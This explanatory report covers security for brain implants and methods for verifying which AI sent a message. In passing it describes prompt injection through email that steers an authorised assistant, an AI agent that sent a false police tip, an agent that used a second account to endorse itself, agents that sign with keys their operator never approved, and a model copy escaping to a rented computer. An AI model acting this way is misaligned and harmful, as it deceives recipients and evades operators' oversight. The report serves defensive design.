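A tag does not prevent replay, because a recorded command keeps its valid tag. The sender therefore puts a higher number in each new message before computing the tag, and the implant rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. The implant has to store the last accepted number in memory that is not erased when the battery runs out, or old commands will work again when the power returns. Bagley and colleagues say that replay is also the easiest way to feed false data to a device that records from the brain, and that many such devices have no protection against it.

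Finally, the implant needs rules about what each sender may do. Schroder and colleagues recommend one login that can only read data and another that can change settings, which the user or doctor would use only on trusted devices. Deep brain stimulators already have a similar restriction, which lets patients adjust their own stimulation only within limits set by a doctor. The implant itself has to enforce such rules, because anyone who takes over a phone can remove rules that exist only in its app.

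Even on a well-built link, an eavesdropper can tell when the devices communicate and roughly how much they send, and a strong enough radio signal can block the link. The chips that do the encryption can also leak information. Researchers have recovered secret keys from several metres away by measuring a device's faint radio emissions.

Engineers have understood most of these protections for decades. Web browsers combine several of them in a standard called TLS, but Bagley and colleagues report that brain devices have no comparable standard. They blame inconsistent use of existing methods more than a lack of suitable cryptography.

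### Power, emergencies and companies that close

Each calculation in an implant uses power and warms the surrounding tissue. The 2020 survey treated 15 milliwatts as the safe maximum, and Schroder and colleagues say most advanced devices left out encryption to save power. But HALO, an experimental processor described in the same paper as the survey, included encryption and stayed within the limit.

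The power needed for encryption also depends on the amount of data. The Neuralink design in the survey recorded from 3,072 channels 18,600 times a second at 10 bits per sample, or about 571 million bits per second before compression. Medtronic's device recorded from four channels 250 times a second, also at 10 bits per sample, or 10,000 bits per second. A command to change the stimulation might need a few hundred bits, including its tag and number. Limited power can therefore explain why a device doesn't encrypt everything it records, but it is a poor reason to leave commands unprotected.

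Visual implants need a steadier flow of commands, but sending a device four bits for each of 544 electrodes 30 times a second would take only about 65,000 bits per second.

An attacker could also drain an implant's battery by sending repeated false requests, because the implant uses energy even to reject a message. *Advancing Brain-Computer Interface Closed-Loop Systems for Neurorehabilitation* (2025) lists this among the risks to brain implants. In 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues, who had shown that they could reprogram an implantable heart defibrillator by radio, built a prototype defence. It used energy from the sender's own radio signal to check the sender's identity, so a false request would not use the battery.

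Very strict access controls could harm the patient. A surgeon may need to switch off a stimulator before an urgent operation, when the patient is unconscious and the usual clinic is closed. A master key shared by all hospitals would solve this, but a single leak would expose every patient. Requiring skin contact for access is a better compromise, since an attacker who can touch the patient could already hurt them in simpler ways. An emergency login could also allow only a few actions. However, switching the stimulator off is not always safe, because some patients deteriorate quickly without stimulation.

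Implants also need a way to receive software updates without surgery. Schroder and colleagues recommend checking the integrity of each update when the phone downloads it and transfers it, and again when the implant installs it. They also want implants to be able to return to a stable version if an update fails. This ability needs to be restricted, because an attacker could use it to reinstall an old version that has a known flaw but still carries the maker's valid signature.

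Heart implants show that updates are possible but carry some risk. In 2017 Abbott released a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, which took a short clinic visit to install. Past experience suggested that about 0.003% of devices could stop working completely during the update, or about 14 if every patient had it. There were no known attacks on these patients, so they and their doctors had to weigh the small risk of the update against an unknown risk of attack.

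Implants stop getting updates if their manufacturer shuts down. More than 350 people had received retinal implants from Second Sight when it came close to collapse in 2020, and users could no longer count on repairs or spare parts. If the manufacturer of a wireless implant collapsed, there might be nobody able to sign a software fix for a newly discovered security flaw.

A company that bought the maker's assets might also acquire its signing key, which would let it change the software in former customers' implants. The PRIMA retinal implant changed owners in 2024, when Science Corporation acquired it after its French developer, Pixium Vision, became insolvent. Makers could deposit their keys and software with an independent organisation that would take over support if they closed.

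Schroder and colleagues recommend letting users turn off an implant's radio themselves, which can make them less dependent on the maker. According to *Security of implantable medical devices with wireless connections*, Dick Cheney, then US vice-president, asked for the wireless functions of his heart implant to be disabled because he was worried about assassination. However, an implant can't receive security updates while its radio is off.

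### Can a light-driven implant check anything?

PRIMA avoids many of these difficulties because the chip inside the eye has no battery to drain, no radio to attack and no software to corrupt. But the chip is too simple to check a signature or store the number of the last message.

The chip's main protection is that it is hard to reach. An attacker would have to focus a bright pattern through the user's pupil and onto a 2-millimetre square that moves with the eye. Ordinary surroundings don't contain nearly enough light of the right kind. Anyone close enough to use a special projector would probably find it easier to tamper with the glasses.

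The glasses and the pocket computer therefore have to provide the protection. They should run only software signed by the maker and restrict which apps can send images to the projector. They have bigger batteries than an implant and can get warm without heating the retina. If a cryptographic method fails, the maker can replace the external equipment and leave the chip in place.

Engineers could probably build a retinal chip that authenticates its input, since Halperin's prototype did its cryptography without using a battery. They would have to fit memory, a processor and a secret key into the eye and maintain them for years. The gain would be small, because the chip could reject only light from other projectors, and false images would still pass the check if an attacker controlled the real glasses.

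An implant that receives commands by radio lacks this physical protection and has to check the commands itself. The number of links can also grow quickly. The latest ICVP recipient, for example, has 34 wireless stimulators. Schroder and colleagues say that in any system with several implants, each unit should verify the commands it receives, including those from other units.

### What the December 2026 findings mean for implants

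Diffie and Hellman's method is secure only if nobody can work out the secret numbers from the ones the devices send, which in the small example means getting from 8 to the phone's secret 3. Most public-key cryptography now in use depends on the difficulty of either this kind of problem or splitting a very large number into its prime factors. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a powerful quantum computer could solve both. No such computer is known to exist, but in 2024 NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems that should also be hard for quantum computers.

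On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

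Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed two days earlier that the discovery was genuine and concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

Without the names of the algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether a particular implant is vulnerable. But the recommended remedy, NIST's post-quantum standards, replaces methods for agreeing keys and signing messages, so the weaknesses are probably in those methods and not in the ciphers that then encrypt the messages.

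Encrypted brain recordings may already be at risk, because an eavesdropper can store them now and read them once a way to break the encryption becomes available, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Bagley and colleagues also expect future software to extract information from old recordings that current software cannot.

Commands are different, because a forged command works only if an implant still accepts the old type of signature when somebody learns to fake it. This gives makers time to act, but implants last a long time. A device implanted in 2027 that lasts 12 to 15 years will be in use until sometime between 2039 and 2042. The British agency wants organisations to have moved their highest-priority systems to post-quantum methods by the end of 2030.

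Software updates need this protection most urgently, because anyone who can forge the maker's signature on an update may be able to replace all the implant's other security rules.

Whitehouse said that people whose devices update automatically would receive the new protection without doing anything. That will cover most phones, but not an implant that needs a clinic visit for each update or cannot change its cryptography at all. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that the US National Security Agency has warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. The agency was addressing operators of sensitive government networks, who can replace such equipment without the surgery needed to replace an implant.

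A signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes up 2,420 bytes, about 38 times as much as a common older type. The difference hardly matters on a phone, but the designers of a small implant need to reserve enough memory and power for it from the start.

An implant and its external processor could avoid public-key methods for everyday commands by sharing a secret key installed at the factory. Known quantum attacks weaken this kind of cryptography much less. But replacing a lost processor would require someone to have kept a copy of the key, which a thief could steal.

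The new standards may not last the whole life of an implant either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. At the end of November, Anthropic described a theoretical quantum attack on the standards intended to replace today's encryption. This attack is separate from the weaknesses announced on 5 December.

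Being able to change algorithms is therefore more important than choosing the perfect one. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reaches the same conclusion about computer systems in general. An implant could also require every update to carry both an old and a new type of signature, so that an attacker would have to break both.

In a passage that Willison reproduced in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because engineers are already choosing replacements for the old methods. This is a good argument about systems still in development, but it is less reassuring for someone whose implant can use only the old methods.

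### When the sender has permission

All these protections are designed to keep out strangers. If the user has authorized an AI assistant to send messages, its messages will arrive with a valid key, tag and number even if they are mistaken or manipulative. Encryption may make the problem worse by hiding a manipulative message from anyone else who could have noticed the manipulation.

An outsider can also exploit an authorized AI assistant without breaking the encryption, using an attack called prompt injection. Suppose the assistant reads the user's email, and a stranger sends an email containing hidden instructions to display a warning about a train. If the assistant follows the instructions, the implant receives a correctly authenticated message from a permitted sender.

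People with legitimate access can also misuse it. Schroder and colleagues mention the risk that someone might use a doctor's login to send harmful commands. Pugh and colleagues imagine a harder case in which Betty, who has severe anorexia, agrees to deep brain stimulation that seems to help her eat. She later becomes reluctant to continue because she regards anorexia as part of who she is, and her worried parents consider taking control of the device. Doing so without permission would be brainjacking. If a clinic had given them a login, the same commands would pass every security check, but Betty would have no more say over her own brain than if they had taken control without permission.

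A partial answer is to build limits into the implant that no sender can remove. A circuit can cap the stimulation whatever the software requests, although its designers have to choose the right quantity to cap. The electric charge in a pulse, Q, equals its current, I, multiplied by its duration, t:

Q = I × t

Suppose a charge above 8 units is unsafe, and the maker limits the current to 4 units and the duration to 4 units. A pulse at both maximums is within both limits but delivers a charge of 16 units, twice the safe amount. The circuit therefore has to limit the charge directly.

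Fixed limits can also interfere with treatment. A patient may need stronger stimulation as a disease progresses, and a limit that is too low could require another operation. The safe level can also change. Bagley and colleagues point out that a doctor might prescribe a medicine that makes seizures more likely without realising that the implant's settings need adjusting.

The maker can restrict the AI's access separately from the strength of the stimulation. For example, an assistant might be allowed to show a short text a few times an hour, but never to change a medical setting or install software. The device should enforce these restrictions itself instead of relying on instructions to the model. A list of forbidden actions can easily miss one, as happened with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

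Such limits can prevent injury, and a cap on the number of messages can stop an assistant from pestering its user, but neither can stop the assistant from misleading the user. A false warning about a train needs no more current than a true one and can stay within the hourly cap.

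## How can a person check which AI sent a message?

A person usually can't tell which AI sent a message, at least from the message alone. In 2026 a recipient can sometimes confirm that a message is linked to a company's key or web domain, but can rarely confirm which model wrote it and almost never who told the model to write it. Engineers have methods for checking all three, but they designed most of them for websites and business customers. Different methods check different things, so the recipient first has to decide whether "which AI" means the company, the model, or whoever instructed it.

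### Five answers to one question

When Alexander Yue's agent emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin, the question "Which AI sent this?" had at least five correct answers.

| Meaning | In Shevlin's case | What could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic, which made the model | A signature with the company's key |
| Account | The agent's email account | The mail provider's records |
| Model weights | A version of Claude | Attestation or, less reliably, a statistical test |
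| Running copy | The agent that Yue started, with its own memory | An ID for that copy |
| Person behind it | Yue | A permission that Yue had signed |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, similarly separate the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority a person has delegated. They argue that confusing these leads people to the wrong solution. For example, two companies can run identical weights with different instructions, and even a perfect test of the weights would not distinguish their services. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard for agents' credentials, records such details in separate fields. Its example credential, for an assistant that manages email, lists the provider (OpenAI), the model (GPT-4), the version, the running copy and the user who delegated the work.

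A running copy is hard to define. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, treat it as roughly one chat session with one user, and count a regenerated answer as the start of a new copy. An agent can also create other agents to do part of its work. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what a service needs to know about one of these helpers, and suggests that it may not always need to know its identity.

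The right meaning of "which AI" depends on what the recipient wants to do. A passenger who gets a warning from "system X" mostly needs to know whether the organisation that runs X vouches for the warning. Someone investigating the false tip to the Philadelphia police needs to find the running copy and its records. A customer who has paid for a particular model wants to know which weights produced the message.

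An account is a weak substitute for any of these. The Mythos 5 agent in the British tests controlled two GitHub accounts and used one to endorse the other. Many agents can also share one credential. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature starts with a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from the whole message. Changing a single letter produces a different hash. The computer then uses the sender's secret key to turn the hash into the signature.

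RSA, one of the oldest methods still in use, shows how this works. The sender chooses two secret prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with a public power, 3. Knowing the primes, the sender can also calculate a secret power, 7, which reverses the effect of the public one. If the hash of the message is 5, the signature is the remainder after dividing 5⁷ by 33:

5⁷ mod 33 = 14

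The recipient raises the signature to the public power:

14³ mod 33 = 5

This matches the hash of the message that arrived, so the check passes. If somebody had changed the message on the way so that its hash was 6, the signature would still give 5 and the check would fail. Anyone who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could work out the 7 and sign any message. Real keys use products more than 600 digits long to prevent this. However, the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December show that cryptographic assumptions can fail.

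The calculation shows only that whoever produced the 14 had the 7. That could be system X, an employee of the company that runs X, a thief, or a program that signs everything it receives. Somebody also has to vouch that the public key belongs to X, because an impostor can make a new pair of keys, sign a forged message with the private key and send the public key with it, and the calculation will still work.

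Many email providers already sign outgoing mail with their domain's key. A valid signature shows that the message passed through a server the domain's owner authorised. This works well against someone who fakes a company's address. It would not have helped Shevlin much, because a webmail provider signs mail from an agent's account the same way it signs mail from a human customer's account.

### Signed identities for AI agents

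Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system its own ID. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as the system's safety documentation, past incidents and the IDs of any agents that created it. They thought contact with humans was one of the settings where IDs would be most useful, because an AI that can persuade people can have much larger effects on the world.

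Such an ID is useful only if it arrives unaltered, comes from its supposed author and belongs to the copy presenting it. Ordinary encryption and signatures can ensure the first two. The third is harder because an attacker can attach a genuine ID to a different agent. The issuer therefore has to bind the ID to each of the agent's outputs, for example by signing the two together. The recipient must also trust the issuer, a problem Chan and colleagues deliberately left aside.

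They also acknowledge a large gap, because a company that runs a model for its customers can issue IDs, but no such company is involved when someone runs a model on their own computer. A person who wanted an agent to pass as human would presumably run the model themselves or leave the ID out.

An agent's ID does not identify the user who gave it instructions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how to link the agent to that user with three records. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two, lists what the agent may do and gives an expiry date. A service that receives all three can check that the agent acts for this user and that the permission covers the request.

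With records like these, Shevlin could have learned on the first day that the agent belonged to Yue. But the records would show only that Yue had given the agent permission, not that it was doing what he wanted. An agent that had obeyed hidden instructions in a web page would present the same valid records.

They would also have revealed Yue's name to a stranger. Flanagan worries that such credentials could let different services link one person's activities, including looking for a new job or managing an illness. Chan and colleagues suggest showing some details only to certain parties, so that a recipient might learn which company ran the agent while only an investigator could learn who used it.

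#### The standard that companies already use

Web Bot Auth, which lets an automated program sign its requests to websites, comes closest to a working system. A company publishes its public keys at a fixed web address. Its program attaches a signature and that address to each request, and the website fetches the keys and uses them to check the signature.

Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, proposed the method in May 2025. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it on 1 September 2026. The method is still a draft, but companies already use it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs only some requests and advises websites to use the signatures alongside older checks. Amazon signs browser traffic from its agent service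 with one key for the whole service, so a signature identifies the service but not the customer using the agent. Amazon plans to add separate keys for customers.

According to the current draft of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a valid signature shows only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It does not show who runs the program, whether the program is harmless or whether anyone has authorised the request. The method is for honest operators who want websites to recognise their programs, but a dishonest operator can abandon an address and set up another.

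The draft also lets a signature leave out the body of a request, which normally carries the text of a web form. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had signed its false tip to the Philadelphia police in the minimum way the draft allows, the signature would have covered the website's address but not the testimony. Anyone able to see the request could have reused the signature with different text until it expired, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Encryption would have hidden the request from strangers on the network, but not from a company that handles the website's traffic. An agent can prevent this kind of reuse by also signing a hash of the text.

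If a thief steals a key, the company's only remedy is to remove it from the published list. Rijo notes that each website will keep accepting the key until the site next refreshes its copy of the list.

The main problem for a person reading a message is that the website does the checking. The Philadelphia site could have recorded that the tip came from Anthropic's software, but a detective would have learned this only if the site passed it on. Some agents never send a signature. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that agents working inside a customer's browser may look exactly like the customer.

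Microsoft Research's *Rethinking trust in direct messages in the AI era* outlined a scheme closer to what recipients need, in which a sender would attach a cryptographic tag linked to an account with a reputation. The recipient's email program would show that reputation, and the recipient could lower it by reporting a bad message. The scheme depends on stopping one sender from opening many accounts, as the Mythos 5 agent did to obtain its "independent" reviewer.

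Official guidance is at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in a NIST discussion paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, what would count as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue and withdraw its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In late October, NIST published a blog post on design principles (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*).

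### What attestation adds

Agent IDs show who vouches for an agent, but the recipient has to trust that party about which model is running. Attestation, in which hardware signs a record of the software running on it, can provide better evidence.

The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot normally read. As software loads into this area, the processor calculates a hash of it. The software then creates a new pair of keys and keeps the secret one inside. The processor signs a report containing the hash, the new public key and a random number that the person checking has just supplied. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. The person checking uses the processor maker's certificate to verify the report, and compares the hash with one that the AI company has published. The software can then sign its messages with the secret key.

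If the software loads only weights with a published hash, the report also connects a message to a particular model. Large models run mainly on graphics processors, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's recent chips extend the protection and the reports to them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that publishes which versions of the model, supporting software and standing instructions it has approved. But attested AI services are not yet in ordinary use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates them as "near-term", meaning two or three years of further work, and reports that none of four major vendors offered them through their standard model interfaces.

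Attestation depends on a secret inside the processor, and researchers have extracted such secrets. In 2025 two teams did so by inserting a device between a machine's memory and its circuit board. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that on some Intel processors an attacker can obtain the key that signs attestation reports and use it to forge them. These attacks require physical access, so a guarded data centre offers real protection. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on one generation of AMD server processors.

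An ordinary report also doesn't show who controls the machine. An attacker could present a real report from a home computer with a trusted company's published certificate, and a careless check would accept the two as a pair. Sakurai proposes that the company sign the unique number of every processor it runs, so the person checking can confirm that the number in the report matches the one in the certificate. This added only about five milliseconds in tests.

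Even a perfect attestation report leaves out what the user typed. Someone could ask an attested model to write a frightening warning about a train, supposedly for a novel, and forward the result to a passenger. The attestation would correctly show which model wrote it.

### Content credentials and watermarks

Content credentials are signed records of how a file was made. An industry coalition called C2PA develops the standard, and companies use it mainly for images, audio and video. OpenAI began adding credentials to its AI-generated images in 2024. The record contains a hash of the content, so a record copied to a different picture will not match it. But a screenshot does not include the record, and many websites remove it when a user uploads a file, so a missing record proves very little.

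A watermark is part of the content itself. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, adds one to the output of Google's models. In text, it uses a secret key to influence the choice among likely next words. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but a detector with the key can find it.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short messages, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the key divides the possible words into two equal halves at each step, and the model picks words from one half, the preferred half, more often. In an ordinary 400-word message, about 200 words would come from the preferred half by chance. If the detector finds 240, the message probably has a watermark, because fewer than 1 in 20,000 ordinary messages would score that high. But "I am system X, do not board the train" has only nine words. Even if all nine came from the preferred half, the chance of that without a watermark would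 be 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. Watermarks are therefore least useful for urgent warnings, which tend to be short and which a recipient might most want to check.

Rewriting a text can also remove its watermark. South and colleagues argue for developing credentials for agents partly because watermarks and provenance records are both unreliable. The bigger limitation is that both methods show how content was made, not who sent it, so an impostor can get a message with Google's watermark by asking Gemini to write it.

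### Testing which model is answering

Patterns in a model's text can reveal which model wrote it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that a customer normally sends a model's name and receives text, with no proof that the named model wrote it. A customer who pays for one model may therefore suspect that the seller is providing a cheaper one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The customer sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each. The test then measures how similar the answers are by counting the positions at which two of them have the same word or piece of a word. Let A be the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, B the average between two answers from the service, and C the average between one answer from each. The difference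 between the models is:

D = A + B − 2C

If both sources run the same model, all three averages should be about equal. With 6 matches each, D is 6 + 6 − 12, or 0. If the service's answers match one another at 8 positions but match the trusted ones at only 5, D is 6 + 8 − 10, or 4. To check whether a D of 4 could be luck, the customer can shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate D, many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D as large as the real one, the difference is statistically significant.

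With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time. The alterations included a watermark and compression that makes a model cheaper to run. The test more easily detected when one model had been swapped for another, except between some closely related models, where the rate was about 75%. Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag only one or two of 31 services running unaltered models. Compression or a software error can also change a model's answers, so the 11 services were not necessarily fraudulent.

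Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026) stayed within its limit for false alarms on 26 honest services. With a few hundred requests, costing a few cents, it could detect a seller who swapped the model in as few as a tenth of cases. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a way of recognising related models that had worked perfectly during development. But on new cases, it could give a result for only half of them, and it recognised only half of the related pairs among those.

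These tests also work best when nobody is trying to defeat them. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes how a seller could undermine several tests, including Gao and colleagues', by training a weak model to imitate a stronger one's habits. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model can pick up another model's habits from earlier text in the same conversation, which could help a seller hide a switch between models partway through.

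A passenger who has received one sentence can't use these tests, because they require many answers to chosen questions and a trustworthy sample for comparison. Even if the sender will answer hundreds of questions, an impostor can forward them to the real model and return its replies.

### How much is a passed check worth?

The value of a check depends on how common forgeries are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 messages attributed to system X is genuine, and the check passes all genuine messages and 1% of forgeries. Out of 100,000 messages, all 100 genuine ones pass, along with 999 of the 99,900 forgeries. Only 100 of the 1,099 messages that pass, or about 9%, are genuine.

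In general, if g is the share of messages that are genuine and f is the share of forgeries that pass, the chance that a passing message is genuine is:

g / [g + (1 − g) × f]

A good signature is almost impossible to forge without the key, so nearly all the forgeries that pass will come from people with stolen keys. If 1 forgery in 10,000 passes, about 10 of the 99,900 get through, and the chance that a message that passes is genuine rises to about 91%.

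| Messages that are genuine | Forgeries that pass | Chance that a passing message is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The last row may be the most realistic for a famous AI that has no approved way to contact strangers. Almost every message in its name would be a forgery, so even a message that passed a very good check would probably be one.

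The second column also depends on how many forgeries thieves send, because one stolen key can sign any number of messages. If thieves' share of all forgeries rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the figure would fall from 91% back to 9%, even with the same cryptography.

Real senders don't always sign either. If only half of X's genuine messages had a signature, the 9% in the first row would drop to about 5%, and a missing signature would no longer prove that a message was forged.

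A second check can help a lot if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two independent checks that each let through 1% of forgeries would together let through 1 in 10,000, which again gives 91%. But if both keys are on the same laptop, the second check adds almost nothing, because a thief who takes the laptop can pass both.

### Could a powerful AI prove itself by solving a hard problem?

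An AI with no trusted key might offer to prove its identity by solving a problem. If system X is the only one that can solve a certain kind of problem, the recipient could set a new problem of that kind and see whether the sender solves it. Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check suit this well. For example, splitting a large number into its prime factors is hard, but anyone can multiply the factors to confirm the answer.

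This kind of challenge is vulnerable to a relay attack, in which an impostor passes the challenge to the real system and returns its answer. In 1976 the mathematician John Conway described a girl who plays two chess grandmasters at the same time, as white against one and black against the other, by copying each one's moves to the other board. Both face an excellent opponent, and she cannot lose to both, even if she knows nothing about strategy. An impostor with a subscription to X can copy X's answers in the same way. A correct answer therefore shows that the sender has access to the ability, directly or through somebody else, but not that the sender is X.

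Measuring distance can expose a relay between an implant and a faraway phone, but it doesn't help here. It relies on nearly instant replies, and X might take seconds to hours to solve a hard problem, so the fraction of a second that a relay adds would be hard to detect.

The recipient could instead include the suspicious message in the challenge, so that the answer would apply only to that message. To get an answer from X, an impostor would then have to show X the message, and X might reply that it never sent it. This could work if X kept a reliable record of its messages and always checked it. But people would then be relying on the record to identify the sender, and the company could let them search it without a challenge.

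A correct solution is some evidence that a message came from X when few people have access to X. If X is unreleased and only a hundred employees can use it, a correct answer rules out most ordinary fraudsters. The answer could still have come from one of those employees, someone who broke into their accounts, or another equally capable system. Failure can be more informative, since a sender who cannot solve what X solves easily is probably not X, unless it is a weaker version of X or has instructions not to answer.

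### When an AI can reach its own key

Every method based on keys depends on the right party controlling the key. With an AI agent, that party is usually its operator, and a signature is supposed to show that the operator stands behind the message. If the agent can read the key, it can sign messages the operator never approved or give the key to another program, and the recipient would still see a valid signature.

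Meunier and Major state that the signing key is available to the agent when it makes a request. By "agent" they mean the software that builds the request, which can be an ordinary web browser. A developer can therefore still keep the key away from the language model that controls this software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire, that the agent cannot transfer, and that work only within a trusted computing environment.

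One way to do this is to keep the key in a separate device that signs messages on request but never reveals it. An agent could still ask the device to sign something misleading, but the device can refuse certain kinds of message, limit how many it signs and keep a record that the agent cannot edit, which would have made the false tip to the police easier to find.

Model weights can also be copied, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee that only one copy of an agent is running unless its identity depends on particular hardware. A copy without the key is the same model, but it cannot sign as X. If it also has the key, nobody could tell it from the original by its signature. Credentials that expire after an hour would limit the damage, provided the copy could not renew them.

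*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small neural network's weights were calculated directly from its secret key, making it possible to prove that the key and the weights belong together. This method would be hard to apply to a language model, whose weights come from training, and it does not prevent copying, because anyone with the key can calculate the weights again.

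Suppose a copy of X escaped to a rented computer and sent someone a message. It could truthfully say that it was X, in the sense that it had the same weights. It might also produce a genuine attestation report, since the right software would be running on a real processor. The recipient could tell that the company did not run this processor by checking a certificate that lists the company's own processors, like the one Sakurai proposes. The company could also withdraw any key the copy had taken, and the copy's messages would then fail the check even though the same model had written them.

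## What if the device that displays the check cannot be trusted?

If a person cannot trust the device that displays a check, the result is not evidence, and they need to confirm it by a means the device does not control. Nobody can do the arithmetic for a digital signature in their head, so a device has to do it and report the answer. Whoever controls the display can make it show "verified" without doing the arithmetic.

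A false result on a phone would appear only on that phone's screen, and the owner could check another device. A mixed-reality headset redraws the wearer's whole view, so it could also change how the other device's screen looks to the wearer.

Most existing defences work against a malicious app. Fewer work against a compromised operating system, the software that runs a device's apps and controls its hardware. Even fewer would help someone whose implant supplies their sight.

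### A key combination that no app can intercept

The problem is much older than headsets. On a shared office computer, a malicious program could draw a perfect copy of the sign-in box, record the user's password, and then show an error message. The user would probably assume they had mistyped.

The US Department of Defense addressed this in its criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, which it first issued in 1983 and made a standard in 1985. The book required highly rated systems to have a trusted path, a connection between a person and the trusted part of the system that other software can neither imitate nor alter. At a level called B2, the path was for signing in, and only the user could start it. At the stricter B3 level, it also covered other sensitive moments, such as changing the secrecy level of the user's session, and the trusted part of the system could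 start it too. The path had to be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths".

The path is safer when the user starts it. When a box appears unprompted, the user has to judge it by its appearance, which an impostor can copy. A user who has just pressed a key that only the trusted part of the system can receive has better reason to believe that the trusted part is responding.

Many office workers use a trusted path every day when they press Ctrl+Alt+Del to sign in to Windows. Microsoft's *Why is Control-Alt-Delete the secure attention sequence (SAS)?* (2005), an engineer's recollection, explains that the designers of Windows NT needed a key combination that no application could intercept. They chose Ctrl+Alt+Del because it was the only one that existing programs did not already use, since it restarted the computer. According to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Windows startup*, Windows registers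 the combination as it starts up, before any other application can claim it. Some tablets use physical buttons instead, such as power and volume-down pressed together, according to Microsoft's *How does Windows decide what instructions to provide for unlocking the PC?*

This protection fails if people type a password into a box that appeared without the key press. It also fails if an attacker has taken over Windows itself, because the attacker's software can then respond to the keys.

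Some people cannot press the keys. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* describes a setting, created for people with certain physical impairments, that removes the requirement but leaves them more exposed to fake sign-in boxes. Many people who receive brain implants are paralysed, so their trusted path would need a different kind of signal.

### Why both directions need protection

A trusted path has to protect both what the person sees and what they send back. Suppose a customer wants to approve a payment of £20. Malicious software that controls only the screen can show £20 when the request is for £2,000, so the customer approves the wrong payment. If the software controls only the keyboard, the customer will see £2,000 and refuse, but the software can send "approve" anyway.

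In February 2025 thieves used a false display to steal about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. They altered the web page on which staff approved transfers. The page showed a routine transfer, but the request staff signed gave the thieves control of the funds. The signatures were valid, and staff used separate signing devices, but these showed the request in a form that was hard to interpret.

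A separate device helps only if it shows what the person is approving in terms they understand. Some banks give customers a small card reader that displays the amount and the recipient's account number before it produces an approval code. The card reader runs no other apps, so an attacker has far fewer ways to take it over than they would with a phone or headset.

### Checks that avoid the suspect display

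If the display can't be trusted, an out-of-band check has to avoid both the display and the sender. A passenger who sees a warning in a headset should take the headset off before looking at a phone or a departures board. Someone whose implant supplies all their sight could have a phone read the message aloud, and someone with a cochlear implant could read it. In general, the check should use a sense that the suspect device does not reach.

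The passenger should also use a telephone number they already know, because the headset could change the digits on a real poster.

#### Comparing short codes

Short codes can reveal an impostor between two devices. Suppose a phone and a pair of glasses exchange public keys, and each calculates a six-digit code from the keys it has sent and received. If an impostor has replaced the keys on the way, the codes will usually differ, and the owner can see this by comparing them.

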